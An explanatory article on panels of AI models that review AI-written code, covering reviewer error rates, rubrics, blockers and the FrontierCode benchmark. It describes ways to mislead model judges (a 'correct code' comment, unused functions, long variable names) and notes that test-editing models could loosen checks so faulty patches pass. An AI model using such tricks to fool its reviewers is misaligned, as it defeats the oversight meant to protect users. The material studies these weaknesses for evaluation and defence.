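# Review panels of AI models for judging AI-written code: how they work and how they fail

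## What is a review panel, and why use one to judge AI-written code?

A review panel is a group of AI language models that separately examine the same code, together with a rule that combines their verdicts into one result. Software companies use panels to decide whether a proposed change may go into a product, and researchers use them to compare AI models that write code. In both cases, the panel does what an experienced programmer used to do, which is read the code and judge whether it is good.

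### What tests catch and what they leave out

Much programming involves changing existing programs. A programmer edits a copy of the current version and proposes the edits to colleagues. On the code-hosting site GitHub, this proposal is called a pull request, and on some other sites a merge request. GitHub's *About pull requests* says that it includes a description, a discussion, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Once the change has the necessary reviews and passes the required checks, someone merges it into the main version.

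Many of the automated checks are tests, which are short programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Tests run quickly and use little computing power, and their results are hard to dispute for the cases they cover. However, they can miss bugs in the cases they don't cover.

In an invented example, an electricity company has a website where customers look up their monthly bills. Working out a bill is slow, so the company asks an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to add a cache, which stores finished results for reuse. The agent builds the label for each stored bill, called the cache key, from the month alone and leaves out the customer's account number. The first customer to ask for a March bill gets the right one, and the program stores it under "March". The next customer to ask for March gets the first customer's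 bill. The tests all pass because they all use the same customer.

*Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes an agent fixing a cache that leaks entries between customers. The agent edits the cache key, adds a test, runs the tests and reports that the fix is correct. The slides recommend that whoever makes a change should not also give the final judgment on it, because their original diagnosis biases any second look.

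Besides leaving some cases untested, tests don't check whether a change is limited in scope or whether people will be able to maintain the code. GitLab warns that agents, by default, tend to produce large changes that mix new behaviour with reformatting and reorganisation, which makes the important lines hard to find. The checklist in MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* covers needless complexity, poor names, duplicated code and weak design, none of which necessarily makes a test fail. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, "More Code, Less Reuse", which found more redundancy and more technical debt (work that a hasty solution leaves for later) in agents' changes than in people's. A project's maintainer might refuse to merge a change that passes every test, so Google requires another engineer to confirm that a change is appropriate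 and does what its author claims.

### Why models, and why several of them

Coding agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the announcement of a commercial review panel, reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year. The share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted its own panel. However, more comments do not guarantee better code, and Anthropic sells the product.

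The obvious substitute for a human reader is a language model acting as judge, which reads the task and the code and gives a verdict. The practice developed in chatbot evaluation, where the 2023 benchmark MT-Bench measured how closely models' verdicts matched people's preferences. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, still treats assessment by experienced developers as the ideal and turns to models because human assessment is impractical at scale. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes the results on code as promising but fragile, because judges approximate human preferences on average but their decisions change with the model, the task format and the wording of the instructions.

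*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) points out that a single reviewer is erratic. It may approve everything without checking, or flag many trivial issues and miss the real problem. *The Star Chamber*, which describes a panel that sends the same code to models from several companies, adds that models with different training notice different things, so an issue that all of them raise deserves more trust. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers share a blind spot, their three approvals are little more reliable than one.

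### The parts of a panel

A panel begins with separate reviewers. Each receives the task and the diff, often with permission to read the surrounding code, and none sees what the others have written. In *The Star Chamber*, every reviewer gets the same question. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, instead describes using up to seven specialists for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Specialists bring focus, but a defect in one specialist's area may never get a second reader.

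A reviewer that crashes has not approved the code, but *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fault that could make a cancelled review count as a completed one. Under the paper's standard, a second model's review counts only if the model received the complete material, gave a usable answer and was independent.

The reviewers work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that they check one by one. For the billing change, it might have three entries: no customer can see another's data; the website shows correct bills; the change touches nothing outside its task. Privacy would be a blocker, a criterion the code must meet to pass. Cloudflare's engineering rules make the same distinction with the words SHOULD and MUST. Breaching a SHOULD produces advice, while breaching a MUST in an enforced rule can stop a merge.

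Reviewers then report findings. A finding is a claim that the code has a specific defect, and a useful one gives the defect's location, its severity and how the code fails. These details let a program or a coordinating model merge duplicates. In the example, reviewers A, B and C produce six distinct findings.

The findings then go to the skeptics, models whose task is to refute findings rather than look for new ones. They meet a practical need. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a method built around such refutation, reports that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, describes a related step that checks each candidate finding against how the code behaves. The results for the six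 findings on the billing change are as follows.

| | Finding | Reported by | In fact | Skeptics' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key leaves out the account number, so customers can see each other's bills | A, B | True | Stands |
| 2 | After the company corrects a bill, the website still shows the old one | A | True | Refuted: "issued bills never change" |
| 3 | The change also rewrites an unrelated date function | C | True | Stands |
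| 4 | A blank month crashes the program | B | False: an earlier check stops blank months | Refuted |
| 5 | A call to the cache has its inputs in the wrong order | C | False | Refuted |
| 6 | Two servers will overwrite each other's stored bills | C | False: each server has its own cache | Stands |

A combining rule turns what is left into one result. The rule may be a majority vote, a requirement that all reviewers agree, or another model that weighs the reviews. Cloudflare uses a table of conditions that deliberately leans towards approval. A single warning does not stop a merge, but any critical finding does. Under a rule like this, finding 1 is enough to send the billing change back to the agent, because it breaks a blocker.

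A person or a program must then act on the panel's result. At Cloudflare, a program does this and can block a merge, but a human reviewer can overrule it by writing "break glass" in a comment. Engineers did so 288 times in the first 30 days, or on 0.6% of merge requests. The low rate suggests that they find the blocks tolerable, though it doesn't show how many bad changes the panel let through. Anthropic leaves approval to people. Its panel never blocks a merge by itself, although a customer can write a program that reads the findings and blocks merges.

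Prices vary widely. Cloudflare reports an average of $1.19 per review and a median time of under four minutes, while Anthropic reports $15–25 and about 20 minutes.

### Counting the errors

A reviewer can err by approving something bad (false acceptance) or rejecting something good (false rejection). The thing being judged may be a piece of code or, for a skeptic, a finding. Here are the counts for the skeptics in the example.

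| | Real defect | No defect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding stands | 2 | 1 (false acceptance) |
| Finding refuted | 1 (false rejection) | 2 |

Two further measures describe a whole set of findings. Precision is the share of reported findings that are true, and recall is the share of real defects that the findings include. Three of the six findings were true before the skeptics checked them, so precision was 50%. Suppose the change has a fourth real defect that nobody reported: the cache also stores error messages, so one brief failure keeps reappearing. Recall was therefore 75% (three of four). After the skeptics' check, precision rises to 67% (two of three) and recall falls to 50% (two of four).

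The skeptics got two findings wrong, but the panel still reached the right verdict because, by luck, neither was finding 1. If they had wrongly refuted finding 1, the panel would have accepted the faulty change, and it would have gone into the product.

Trębacz and colleagues offer a way to think about how much recall is worth giving up for precision. The value of showing a finding to a programmer is the chance that it is right times what it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. If, to use invented figures, a true finding saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20 in lost patience, then a finding is worth showing only if it has a better than 37.5% chance of being true. OpenAI chose to give up some recall in its deployed reviewer, on the grounds that people switch off a noisy tool. It made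 the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses while training coding models, because there a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

The literature uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) treats correct code as the positive case, so a false positive is faulty code that the reviewer accepted. In *Refute-or-Promote* and Anthropic's documentation, the positive is a reported defect, so a false positive is a false alarm. A lower false-positive rate may therefore mean that the reviewer accepts less faulty code or that it raises fewer false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a study of hardware designs, counts buggy code as the positive but avoids the ambiguity by reporting false acceptance and false rejection rates.

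### Deciding on a change and ranking models

Some panels decide whether to accept code. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), committees of models accept or reject database queries written by another model. Other judges compare the models that wrote the code. *DevBench* (2026) had a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score code from several models for relevance and helpfulness, without telling it which model had written each piece. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used three judges and an adjudicator to label how coding agents had checked their own work.

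The two uses tolerate different errors. Write *a* for the judge's false acceptance rate, *r* for its false rejection rate and *s* for the share of a contestant's code that is really sound. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that comes to this:

pass rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*) × *s*

In one worked example, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Suppose one contestant writes sound code 80% of the time and another 60%. The judge passes 78% of the first contestant's code and 66% of the second's. Both scores are wrong and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, but the ranking is still correct. The judge's leniency becomes dangerous when the same judge decides which changes to merge. Of 1,000 changes from the better contestant, 200 are faulty, and the judge lets 60 of them into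 the product.

Some evidence from document search suggests that judges can be equally lenient toward all the systems they compare. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that models marked far more documents as relevant than people did, but they did this for all the search systems, so the ranking of the systems stayed the same. Leniency still shrinks the gap between scores, which matters when contestants are close. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) leaves open whether model judges can separate strong systems that differ only slightly.

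Pass rates rank contestants reliably only if the judge is equally lenient to all of them. Suppose 70% of one contestant's code is sound and 65% of another's, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound code from each. If it accepts 30% of the first contestant's faulty code but 50% of the second's, the pass rates are 72% and 76%, and the worse contestant wins. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found judges that were uneven in this way on biology exam questions. For one judge, the factor 1 − *a* − *r* was about 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

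The choice of judge can also matter a lot. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five models rank the same nine AI systems and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, two judges scored 0.889, two scored 0.667, and one scored 0.167.

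## How often is a single model reviewer wrong, and what misleads it?

A panel of three reviewers costs roughly three times as much as one, so it needs to be noticeably more accurate. It is hard to say how accurate one reviewer is, because studies report false rejection rates from 2% to 92% and false acceptance rates from zero to more than 75%. Two studies from 2026 found that reviewers are mostly too strict, while two from 2025 found judges that accepted a lot of faulty code.

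### Reviewers that reject correct code

Jin and Chen gave five models a description of what a Python function should do and an implementation of it, then asked whether the code met the description, without letting the models run it. The more than 700 tasks came from three public sets of programming exercises, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had one correct and one buggy implementation, so the rates of rejecting correct code and accepting buggy code come from the same tasks.

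The study used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. A longer one asked for a verdict and then a brief explanation. The fullest asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation followed by corrected code. The results on HumanEval are below, with the false rejection rate before the slash and the false acceptance rate after it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, then explanation and fix |
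|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |

Even with the shortest prompt, the three commercial models rejected about a quarter of the correct programs. All five models rejected more correct code with the fullest prompt than with the shortest, on all three sets of exercises. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none. That is about 14 extra false rejections for each extra bug caught. Adding only a request for an explanation had less consistent effects, and on HumanEval it made Gemini and Mistral slightly less strict.

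Asking for explanations and fixes made the reviewer worse. Both of the longer prompts asked for the verdict first, and a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the explanation came too late to change the verdict. Only the request itself, which the model reads before answering, could make a difference. Jin and Chen suggest that a longer prompt may imply a stricter standard of review. The wording of the fullest prompt may also matter, since two of its three steps apply only to code that the model rejects, and so it reads rather like an instruction to find something to repair. Jin and Chen did not test this possibility, and they tried only one wording of each prompt.

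In nearly half of 4,190 false rejections, the main reason the model gave was a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that the task did not contain, such as rejecting a sound cache in the billing example because it does not empty itself every hour. In a further 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as counting one step too far, and in 12% it misread the task. Objections to style or speed were rare. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that missing context also misled some judges, which objected to code elements that they could not see but that belonged to the standard Java library. Access to the surrounding code might prevent this kind of error, but it would not obviously prevent the others.

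The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictory answers, it rejected code that its explanation treated as correct. Gemini mostly made the opposite error, accepting code and then describing a defect in it. These figures are rough because GPT-4o sorted the answers, including its own.

Jin and Chen also tried using the models' proposed fixes to check their rejections. When a model rejected a program, they ran both the original and the "fixed" version on tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. Many of the fixes repaired nothing, so on HumanEval this cut GPT-4o's false rejections from 71% to 23%, while raising its false acceptances only from 0% to 2%. However, the method relied partly on the exercises' own tests, and a team reviewing new code often doesn't have tests that good.

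### Newer reviewers and hardware designs

The models in that study are no longer current, and its short Python exercises are an easy kind of code. RTLReviewBench, which Mahmud built in November 2026, tests newer models on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It contains a correct module and a faulty one for each of 114 designs, and Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation. In 97 pairs the faulty module is a failed attempt by a code-writing model, and engineers inserted the other 17 faults by hand. Each of 12 reviewers saw the specification and one module at a time.

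Eleven of the 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. They differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected, which ranged from 2% to 59%. Across all 12, Mahmud counted 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. The causes resemble those in the Python study. Reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing or resets, and rejected legal constructs from a newer dialect of the language.

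By default, the reviewers gave a verdict and then a short reason. Mahmud then reversed the order and told them to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding. The table compares the two formats for eight of the reviewers.

| | Bugs missed, verdict first | Correct designs rejected, verdict first | Bugs missed, reasoning first | Correct designs rejected, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
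| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 28.9% |

The weaker reviewers improved a lot, but the strongest barely improved. Mahmud then tested each change separately on the three models that had improved most. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling the models to trace the circuit, but still give the verdict first, lowered accuracy by about 1 point, even though their answers became much longer. Making both changes raised it by 13 points. This fits the explanation above for the Python results, that reasoning helps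 a reviewer if it comes before the verdict. In 15 of the verdict-first answers, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Gemma, for instance, called a circuit correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical function. The models judged all 15 of these cases correctly when they reasoned first.

For two of the models, the gain came with more missed bugs. GPT-4.1 rejected 45 fewer correct designs but missed 8 more bugs, and GPT-4.1 mini rejected 40 fewer but missed 13 more. Most teams would accept that tradeoff, but a team that uses the reviewer as its last check before manufacture might not. Gemma rejected far fewer correct designs without missing any more bugs.

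A reviewer can reach a correct verdict for a false reason. For example, one that rejects most of the code it sees will catch many bugs by accident. This matters in a panel because reviewers pass on findings as well as verdicts. Mahmud had other models, with a human check, compare the reasons for 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts with the real faults, and the reasons identified the real fault 94% of the time. Llama did much worse, flagging 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%.

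A panel could improve only a little on the best single reviewers in this test, since Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged about 97% of the modules correctly. But the modules are short, at 6 to 134 lines, and 97 of the designs come from a public collection whose correct solutions may have been in the models' training data. A reviewer that recognises a published solution will not reject it, so the false rejection rate could well be higher on a company's new code.

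### Judges that accept too much

Other studies found judges too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that judges accepted most of the invalid feedback they saw on students' programs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether human-written entries to programming contests were correct. Across four programming languages, GPT-4o accepted 37–43% of the wrong programs and rejected 10–16% of the right ones. Jin and Chen found nearly the reverse on HumanEval, where GPT-4o, given the shortest prompt, accepted 2% of buggy programs and rejected 26% of correct ones.

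Both studies asked GPT-4o to judge code, so neither the generation of the model nor the difference between code and feedback can explain the gap. The prompts did differ. Moon and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. In Mahmud's experiment, this kind of change made several reviewers less strict and some of them more likely to miss bugs, which matches the direction of the gap. But Mahmud tested the effect on other models and on hardware, and the shift in missed bugs was much smaller than the gap between the two GPT-4o results. The prompt probably explains only part of the difference.

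The kind of fault may explain some of the rest. Many of Jin and Chen's buggy programs contain deliberately inserted faults, whereas the contest entries contain mistakes people made while trying to solve the problem. Mahmud compared the two kinds on 42 hardware designs for which both were available. The 12 reviewers missed the genuine bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial one in 9 of 504. An artificial bug often changes a single symbol, while a genuine one sits in code that otherwise looks reasonable. The rate of false rejection barely changed. Studies with inserted faults therefore probably understate how often reviewers miss bugs, although this experiment did not include Python or contest programs.

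Error rates also depend on the model. On the same contest programs and with the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter than GPT-4o, rejecting 33–38% of the correct programs and accepting 15–27% of the wrong ones. Mahmud's results suggest that newer models are better reviewers, but the effect of age is hard to separate from the effect of how much a model writes. Seven of the reviewers typically used more than 380 tokens (word fragments, including any hidden reasoning) for a correct answer, and none of them rejected more than 16% of the correct designs. The other five typically used fewer than 100, and all of them rejected at least 29%. The older o4-mini, which reasons at length, rejected fewer correct designs than the newer GPT-5.4, which answered briefly. Nobody has yet varied either age or length across model generations while holding the other fixed.

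A reviewer has to look for faults itself when it judges a program, but when it judges feedback, it is given a fluent claim and the easiest response is to agree. This is a plausible reason for the leniency that Jain and colleagues found, and it would matter a great deal for skeptics, who judge findings rather than code. It is still a guess, because none of these studies gave the same judges both code and feedback and compared the error rates.

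The share of items that are faulty, known as the base rate, does not directly affect either error rate, because one is measured only on good items and the other only on bad ones. But it can make a bad reviewer look accurate. In the study by Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

The share of a reviewer's rejections that are justified also depends on the base rate of faulty changes. Suppose a company uses a reviewer with GPT-5.4's verdict-first error rates from the hardware test, and 75 of its next 1,000 changes are faulty. The reviewer catches about 72 of those but also rejects about 267 sound changes, so only about one rejection in five is justified. If 500 of the changes were faulty, more than three rejections in four would be justified. Jin and Chen and Mahmud both used equal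 numbers of correct and faulty programs, so a team whose code is mostly sound can expect a much larger share of false alarms among its rejections than the accuracy figures in these studies suggest.

### Order, length and comments

A judge comparing two answers can be swayed by their order, which has nothing to do with whether the code works. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this effect in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers to general instructions. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the answers swapped places, compared with 12–15% for the more accurate MiniMax M2 models. Across the eight judges tested, accuracy was closely correlated with resistance to reordering, but every judge changed some verdicts.

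Those tasks did not involve code, but *Bias in the Loop* used pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. The small judge Qwen3-4B picked the correct program 67.5% of the time when that program came first and 75.4% when it came second. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B instead favoured the first position. It changed its choice on 20 of 114 hardware pairs when the order was swapped, and in 16 of those it chose whichever module came first. The strongest reviewers in that study changed their choice at most once. So the direction of the bias is not predictable, but showing each pair in both orders reveals it. Most merge decisions involve judging one change at a time, so this problem does not arise there.

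*Bias in the Loop* also added short notes about the answers without changing the answers. One note described the first program as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. On difficult repair tasks, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43% to 62% when the first program was correct and lowered it from 55% to 37% when the first program was wrong, so the judge was evidently following the label. Qwen3-4B is a weak judge, and the general-purpose Qwen model often failed to give a verdict in the required format, so these results are weak evidence about the best current reviewers. But a note about irrelevant qualities such as rich formatting also cut the accuracy of the study's GPT judge from 77% to 63% on one task.

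Model reviewers often overrate longer answers. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler, their measure of length bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Moon and colleagues padded code with functions that the program never used. Adding one function had no consistent effect across models, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 37% to 53%. Using random variable names 24 letters long raised it from 37% to 48%.

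Comments had the largest effects in that study. The words "correct code" at the top of a Python program raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 37% to 49%. Comments that described the wrong task raised the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o rejected from 14% to 40%. Telling the judge to write test cases before scoring reduced some of these effects but did not remove them, and it made the judge slightly less accurate on unaltered code.

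### Coding style and the "effort halo"

A model's stylistic habits are harder to remove than a comment, and Faros AI's *The effort halo* reports that they can distort comparisons between coding models. Faros is reporting on its own judge, which is part of a service it sells. The service replays a customer's past programming tasks with different AI models and compares the results. One model writes a rubric for each task, and another scores each patch (a proposed set of edits) from 0 to 1 without seeing which model wrote it.

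Faros looked at patches that seven coding models wrote for 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a public collection of programming tasks. Patches that failed their tests received average scores from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model wrote them. Some of this difference is justified, because a better programmer's failed patches tend to come closer to working, so Faros then compared only patches that passed none of a task's tests. Patches from the highest-scoring model still averaged 0.86, although that model solved only 16% of the tasks overall. Patches from a model that solved 33% scored lower.

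Faros considers its strongest evidence to be a comparison that keeps the model the same and changes only the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with the Agentless harness and 0.47 with SWE-agent, and those by GPT-4o averaged 0.61 and 0.40. Faros concludes that the difference follows the style of the code. This conclusion is premature because a harness can also change how close a failed patch comes to working. The earlier comparison is better evidence because these averages cover all failed patches, not only those that passed no tests.

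Models with inflated scores wrote more comments, more logging (lines that record what a program is doing) and more error handling. But when Faros added these features to failed patches, the judge's scores did not rise. Extra comments changed the average score by less than 0.01, and a mixture of logging, error handling and comments lowered it by 0.05 in Python and 0.07 in TypeScript and JavaScript. By elimination, Faros attributes the inflated scores to the overall way a model organises its code, but acknowledges that this is an inference because no experiment isolated that structure.

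In practice, the bias is a problem only when comparing models of similar ability. Ranking the models by their average scores on failed patches gave nearly the same order as ranking them by real ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. Faros estimates that its uncorrected judge can reliably separate models whose scores differ by at least about 0.07, or roughly ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. It now treats smaller differences as ties unless results from real tests support a ranking. Faros has a commercial interest in presenting the bias as measurable and correctable, but other teams can run the basic audit on their own judges using only a set of failed patches and their scores.

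Faros and Moon and colleagues both tested whether comments in code mislead a judge, and got different results. Faros added professional-sounding comments to failed patches, claiming they were correct and complete, and the average score rose by only 0.003. Moon and colleagues found that a two-word comment made GPT-4o accept many more wrong programs. The studies used different judges and different instructions. Moon and colleagues asked whether a whole program was correct, while Faros's judge checked each patch against a list of specific requirements. The list may have protected the judge from the misleading comments, but neither study tried both kinds of instruction on the same judge.

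## How does a rubric turn code quality into a score?

A judge can give a patch one overall score, choose between two patches, or answer a list of yes-or-no questions about a patch. Suppose the leaking billing cache has reached customers, and the company asks several models to repair it. If a judge gives one repair 7 out of 10, the company can average that score with others. But it can't tell which faults lost the repair three points, so it can only check the score by reviewing the code again.

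A choice between two repairs is easier to check because a programmer can pick from the same pair. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time. It also notes that judges comparing pairs favour their own writing, in addition to the effects of order and length described earlier. The better of two repairs may still leak bills, so pairwise comparison suits ranking models more than deciding what to merge.

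A programmer can check the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Does each customer see only their own bills?" without evaluating the whole patch. If the judge gets it wrong, the programmer can see exactly where. But somebody has to think of the right questions beforehand, and if none of them covers privacy, a leak of customers' bills would get through.

Some methods mix these forms. *CriterAlign* (2026) describes judges that compare two programs on one criterion at a time and answer A, B or tie. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses criteria to explain why models and developers choose different code samples. It scores each pair of samples on a list of qualities to find which ones the two groups value differently.

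*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that models and people agreed much better on yes-or-no answers (0.72–0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on a scale with a third level for partial credit (0.53–0.57). They were judging research reports rather than code, and part of the drop occurs simply because three options leave more room to disagree than two.

*SWR-Bench* (2025) tested two ways of deciding which of two code reviews was better. One judge scored each review from 1 to 10, and the other used a checklist of specific points the review should cover. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the checklist judge's agreement with human experts ranged from 53 to 62, and the 1-to-10 judge's ranged from 31 to 45. But the checklist also gave its judge definite points to look for, so splitting the judgment into parts may not explain the whole difference.

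### How FrontierCode checks a patch

FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. It assesses whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The first version has 150 tasks. Patches are scored on six qualities, most of which are checked by running code.

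| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Adds its own tests to the project and runs them | All the tests pass |
| No damage to existing features | Runs a command in the project | The command succeeds |
| Clean build and formatting | Runs a command in the project | The command succeeds |
| Useful new tests | Runs the agent's tests on the original code | The tests fail |
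| Limited scope | Compares the diff with set limits | The diff stays within them |
| Code quality | Has a language model read the diff against a written criterion | The model's score reaches a threshold |

The fourth check is that the new test fails on the broken code, because an agent that repairs a bug should also write a test that would have caught it. In the billing example, a test that uses only one customer passes on the leaking version and so misses the bug, while a test in which two customers ask for the March bill fails. Failing on the broken code is not enough, since a test that fails on every version would also do so, as would one that merely calls a function the old code lacks. The new test must also pass on the repaired code, and the bug must be the reason it fails on the old code.

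The scope check can list files that the agent may or may not touch and limit the number of changed lines. Once the maintainer has written these rules, applying them takes no judgment. When a rule concerns the nature of a change, such as whether it stays inside one function, a language model decides whether the change follows the rule.

On open-ended tasks, fixed tests can also reject good code because of a name. If the benchmark's test calls `clear_cache` and the agent has named its function `reset_cache`, the test fails even though the function works. Cognition built a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the tests or the application code to make them compatible before the tests run. This makes the grading fairer to unusual solutions, but the result now depends partly on the model's edits. If the model loosens an expected result while changing a name, a faulty patch can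 pass.

The language model mainly judges what no command can check, such as readability or whether the code follows the project's conventions. Even for these, the maintainer supplies the requirement. That should help with one failure from the previous section, where reviewers rejected correct programs over requirements they had made up.

### Blockers and the zero score

Besides blockers, FrontierCode has non-blockers, which affect only the score. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is

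score = total weight of the criteria it passes ÷ total weight of all criteria

The table shows an invented rubric for the billing repair, with two patches that both stop the leak. Patch B correctly adds the account number to the cache key, but it builds the key with its own code instead of calling the function the rest of the project uses.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
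| Customers see only their own bills | Blocker | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Existing features still work | Blocker | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The key comes from the project's shared function | Blocker | 1 | Yes | No |
| The new test fails on the leaking version | Non-blocker | 2 | No | Yes |
| Variable names are clear | Non-blocker | 1 | No | Yes |

Patch A scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. Patch B would have scored 90% by weight, but it gets zero for a style fault that no customer could notice. If one contestant wrote both patches, its average score would be 35%, and its pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker, would be 50%. FrontierCode reports both measures.

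Without the zero rule, a patch that leaked bills could still earn 60% for tidy work elsewhere. But the rule also means that a single grading mistake can reduce a sound patch's score to zero. Suppose a language model judges five blockers and wrongly fails sound code on each of them 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, about 10% of sound patches will score zero. A team should therefore hesitate to make anything a blocker if it can't check it by running the code.

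Criteria of this kind can move a model from first place to last. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the AI company Snorkel, reports results with and without its judgments of taste and design. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks on the basic measure, the most of four models, and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. Once taste and design counted, Fable 5 led with 29.1% and GPT-5.5 came last with 15.9%. The scores alone don't show whether GPT-5.5 writes working code that maintainers would dislike or the taste judge shares some of the stylistic biases that Faros tried to measure.

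### When two patches behave the same

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it wherever the program prints a warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages.

Some of the warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer's criterion requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so testing the output can't distinguish the two versions. Because the criterion is a blocker, failing it gives the patch a score of zero.

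The objection to Opus's version is that it works only as long as `LOG_WARNING` writes to standard error. If someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. This is a real weakness, and preventing such split output was arguably the point of having one function for all warnings.

It is less clear that the weakness deserves a zero. The instructions called for the function in every warning message but did not cover messages with several lines. Another maintainer might have merged the patch with a comment, or fixed the extra lines in a minute. If the criterion were a non-blocker with a tenth of the total weight, an otherwise perfect patch would score 90% instead of zero. Most of the score therefore depends on how one person classified one criterion. FrontierCode treats the project's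 own maintainer as the right person to decide, which is reasonable for a benchmark about merging. However, Lu and colleagues do not report having a second maintainer of the same project classify the criteria independently, so we don't know how much the scores depend on personal taste.

### Hardening a rubric

A badly written rubric can accept poor code or reject good code, however careful the judge is. Cognition tries to find such faults before testing any model. The task's author first writes down the reason for each criterion.

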